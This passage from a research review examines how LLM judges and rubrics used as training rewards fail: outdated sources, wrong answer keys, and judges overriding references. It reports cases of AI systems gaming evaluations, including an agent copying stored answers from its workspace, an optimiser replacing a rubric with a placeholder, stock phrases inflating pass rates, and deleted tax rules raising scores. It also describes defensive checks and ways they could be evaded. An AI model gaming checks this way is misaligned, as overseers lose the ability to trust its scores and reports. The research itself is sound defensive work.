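3. The critic marks the answer. If it earns full marks, a quality judge that cannot see the rubric decides whether the defect is real and serious.
4. If it is, a repairer makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the defect.
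5. The change stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer confirms that the valid criteria are intact.

The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change. In the kettle case, an attacker could write a polite refusal that cites the 30-day limit but offers a voucher that doesn't exist. The repairer might then add a criterion against promising anything the rulebook does not allow.

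Yang and colleagues first used nine sets of answer pairs to test whether the rubrics gave the better answer a higher score. They then trained three small models with GRPO on rubrics for 2,000 real user requests. The last three columns show how often GPT-4.1 preferred each model's answers to those of a fixed reference model on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length. ChasingTail is the earlier method that did best on the answer pairs.

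| Rubrics | Better answer identified | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 15.6% | 28.9% | 40.0% |
| Written in one step | 70.1% | 18.2% | 30.2% | 41.7% |
| ChasingTail | 74.0% | 22.8% | 31.9% | 41.9% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% | 24.3% | 33.6% | 42.4% |

RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure, though some of its leads are small. The attacks need to be concrete. The rubrics identified the better answer 71.7% of the time when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, and 72.8% of the time when it wrote answers without deliberate defects. The average number of criteria hardly grew, so most of the benefit came from making the criteria more precise.

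The experiment gives only indirect evidence that RubricArmor prevents reward hacking, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. All three models improved on AlpacaEval even with rubrics written in one step, so the experiment did not reproduce the overall decline that Mahmoud and colleagues observed. GPT-4.1 mini supplied the rewards and GPT-4.1 judged the results, and the two may favour the same kinds of answers. One model also served as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a defect it does not detect would probably survive every round.

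RubricArmor works on single answers and uses no rulebook. Adapting it to agents would be harder because the attacker would have to act in a simulator. If the attacker only wrote a trajectory, it could invent tool results that the shop's software would never return.

### Wrong and outdated sources

Suppose the shop extends its return window from 30 to 45 days and gives the agent the new rulebook, but the critic keeps the old one. If 5% of requests arrive between day 31 and day 45, the critic is still right about the window 95% of the time. But in the other 5%, it consistently scores refusals higher than correct refunds, which trains the agent to ignore the rulebook in its own prompt.

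A capable critic might notice that its source is out of date. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* using internet standards, which newer documents often replace. Judges reviewed answers that cited a replaced standard. They always had the titles, dates and summaries of the standard and its replacement, and sometimes also a line from a record of replacements. The researchers deleted half of the record's 48 entries, so it wrongly listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

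| Judge | Documents only | With incomplete record | With record and a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The judges caught almost every outdated citation when the record was complete, but a simple look-up in code would have done the same. When the record had gaps, they mostly relied on it over the documents they were given. The warning helped three of the four judges but also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 standards that newer documents had updated but not replaced, compared with none when it had the record and no warning.

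Judges also follow wrong answer keys. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), five models marked answers to 1,151 physics questions. The error in their combined mark averaged 12.7% of the available marks without a solution, 8.3% with the correct solution and 31.6% with a deliberately false one. The models followed the false solutions partly because they were instructed to mark strictly against the solution provided.

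The marks still put the physics answers in roughly the same order as human markers did. But this ranking compares answers to different questions, so it is weak evidence that the marks would work for training with GRPO, which compares attempts at the same question. Among those attempts, one that reproduced the false solution would probably get the highest mark.

Incomplete references cause judges to fail correct answers more often than to pass wrong ones. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a judge that had only reference answers was too strict on 66 of 624 answers and too lenient on 5. For 26 correct answers missing from the references, judges' average scores were 0.29 to 0.34 with the references alone and 0.65 to 0.78 with retrieved facts.

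Retrieval also introduces errors. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes wrong verdicts that persisted because the search found too little evidence or the judge misread it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), placing the right source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors that judges caught by 2 to 5 percentage points. It is less clear how often a false statement in a retrieved document leads to a false verdict.

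A model can also misread a correct source and write a wrong criterion into the rubric. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked models to write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence included no trials on preventing infection, but one criterion in the rubric gave full credit for answering 0.0%. An answer written to exploit this rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer stating that no probability could be derived scored 36.

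Qin and colleagues tested rubrics written by 11 models. Depending on the model, an unsupported answer scored at least as well as the honest one on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks. The exact rates are uncertain, because changing only the setup of the model that checked for unsupported claims moved the rate on a harder set of 45 tasks between 33% and 76%. Rubrics that followed the researchers' own notes on what the evidence supported were never exploited on those 45 tasks. This matters for methods like the Los Alamos group's, in which no person checks the criteria.

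These studies of sources measure a judge's verdicts but not what happens when a system learns from them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that learned from wrong labels. In its self-improvement loops, one model rewrites an agent's instructions and keeps the versions that score better, while the model's weights stay fixed. A software error had reversed some human labels, so an agreement without required tax clauses counted as compliant. When the agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge marked the report as a mistake. The loop then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the score but made the agent worse.

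### When the critic trusts its own knowledge

Some judges ignore the source instead. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured this by replacing the correct reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones. The judges had to decide whether an answer matched the reference they were given, even if that reference was wrong. Half of the answers matched, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows results for five of the 13 judges on science questions, where the effect was largest. The wrong references came from other questions.

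| Judge | Correct reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges often rejected answers that matched the wrong reference. The problem almost disappeared when the wrong reference agreed with the judge's prior beliefs, which suggests that the judges understood the task but relied on those beliefs over the reference. A more direct instruction only partly helped, cutting GPT-4o's loss on these questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, and asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2.

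When a critic relies on its own knowledge over the source it is given, the result is sometimes useful for facts, because a critic that rejects a false answer key keeps the agent from learning the error. But a shop's rulebook determines how long its return window is, so the critic has no basis for overriding it. A developer can test whether a critic follows the rulebook by changing the return limit in a copy and checking whether the verdicts change accordingly.

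Judges may rarely override a reference in ordinary grading, where the reference is usually right. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts by hand and found one error, caused by the judge ignoring the reference. Missing material can have a similar effect. You et al. warn that a judge without the facts it needs falls back on its own beliefs and may penalise a valid approach it does not know.

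*Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o leaned toward its own knowledge, and it suggests that stronger models may be more prone to this. GPT-5's results suggest the opposite. The newer judges in the studies of physics marking and internet standards relied too heavily on their sources. As critics get better at following a text, errors in the text may become a larger risk than critics favoring their own knowledge.

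None of these experiments trained an agent on the resulting verdicts. If a critic consistently applied a 60-day window, an agent trained on its verdicts would presumably learn that window instead of the shop's rule, but nobody has measured how strong the effect would be.

### Access to what the critic relies on

Wahi's agents also passed tests by copying the expected answers. In early tests on 47 contract cases, the agent found the answers in results left in its workspace from previous runs. It passed all 47 cases, compared with 68.1% in a clean workspace without tools. The same thing happened in six sets of cases, where scores without copying ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. A database check has the same weakness if the agent can open the correct records.

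A mistake in how one case was written exposed the copying. The case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation of the rules. Honest analysis would not produce that result, so an agent that passed the case must have seen the answer.

Changing what a judge relies on can also raise a score. In another loop, a model was rewriting a judge's instructions to bring its software ratings closer to the reference ratings. It replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring code could then no longer read the judge's output and silently substituted a rating of 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was near the average reference rating, the error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, and the system chose the placeholder as the best version of the rubric.

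In a third loop, the optimiser exploited the judge by making the agent wrap every explanation in stock phrases that the judge favoured. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

Wahi concludes that a judge should advise and that deterministic checks should decide. The proposed system has five layers of protection:

1. The agent works in an isolated environment that contains no stored answers.
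2. Separate components propose, review and apply changes, so none can push a bad change through alone.
3. Code limits the size of each change, looks for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirms that the output format still works. A language model cannot overrule a rejection.
4. The system sets some cases aside and never shows them to the models that propose changes.
5. Each set of cases includes an impossible one, so a perfect score triggers an investigation.

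The system also reruns the tests after each change and reverses the change if the score falls. In about 50 rounds of optimisation, the checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed the code checks and a language model's review but then lowered the score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

The checks leave gaps. Code can find only the patterns that someone has listed. An agent could evade the impossible-case check by copying every answer except that one. No deterministic check can tell whether a judge has treated a typing error as more serious than an illegal contract term. The stock phrases and the deleted tax rules both looked like improvements, and testing again does not help when the judge or the labels are wrong, because the new score depends on them too.

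The evidence comes from one company's private systems, with fewer than 20 cases in most sets and one run per measurement. The loops changed instructions rather than model weights, so reinforcement learning may need different precautions. For example, developers should keep impossible tasks out of the training update. If one of eight attempts at such a task receives a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, GRPO gives the successful attempt an advantage of about 2.6 and reinforces the cheating that the task was meant to expose.
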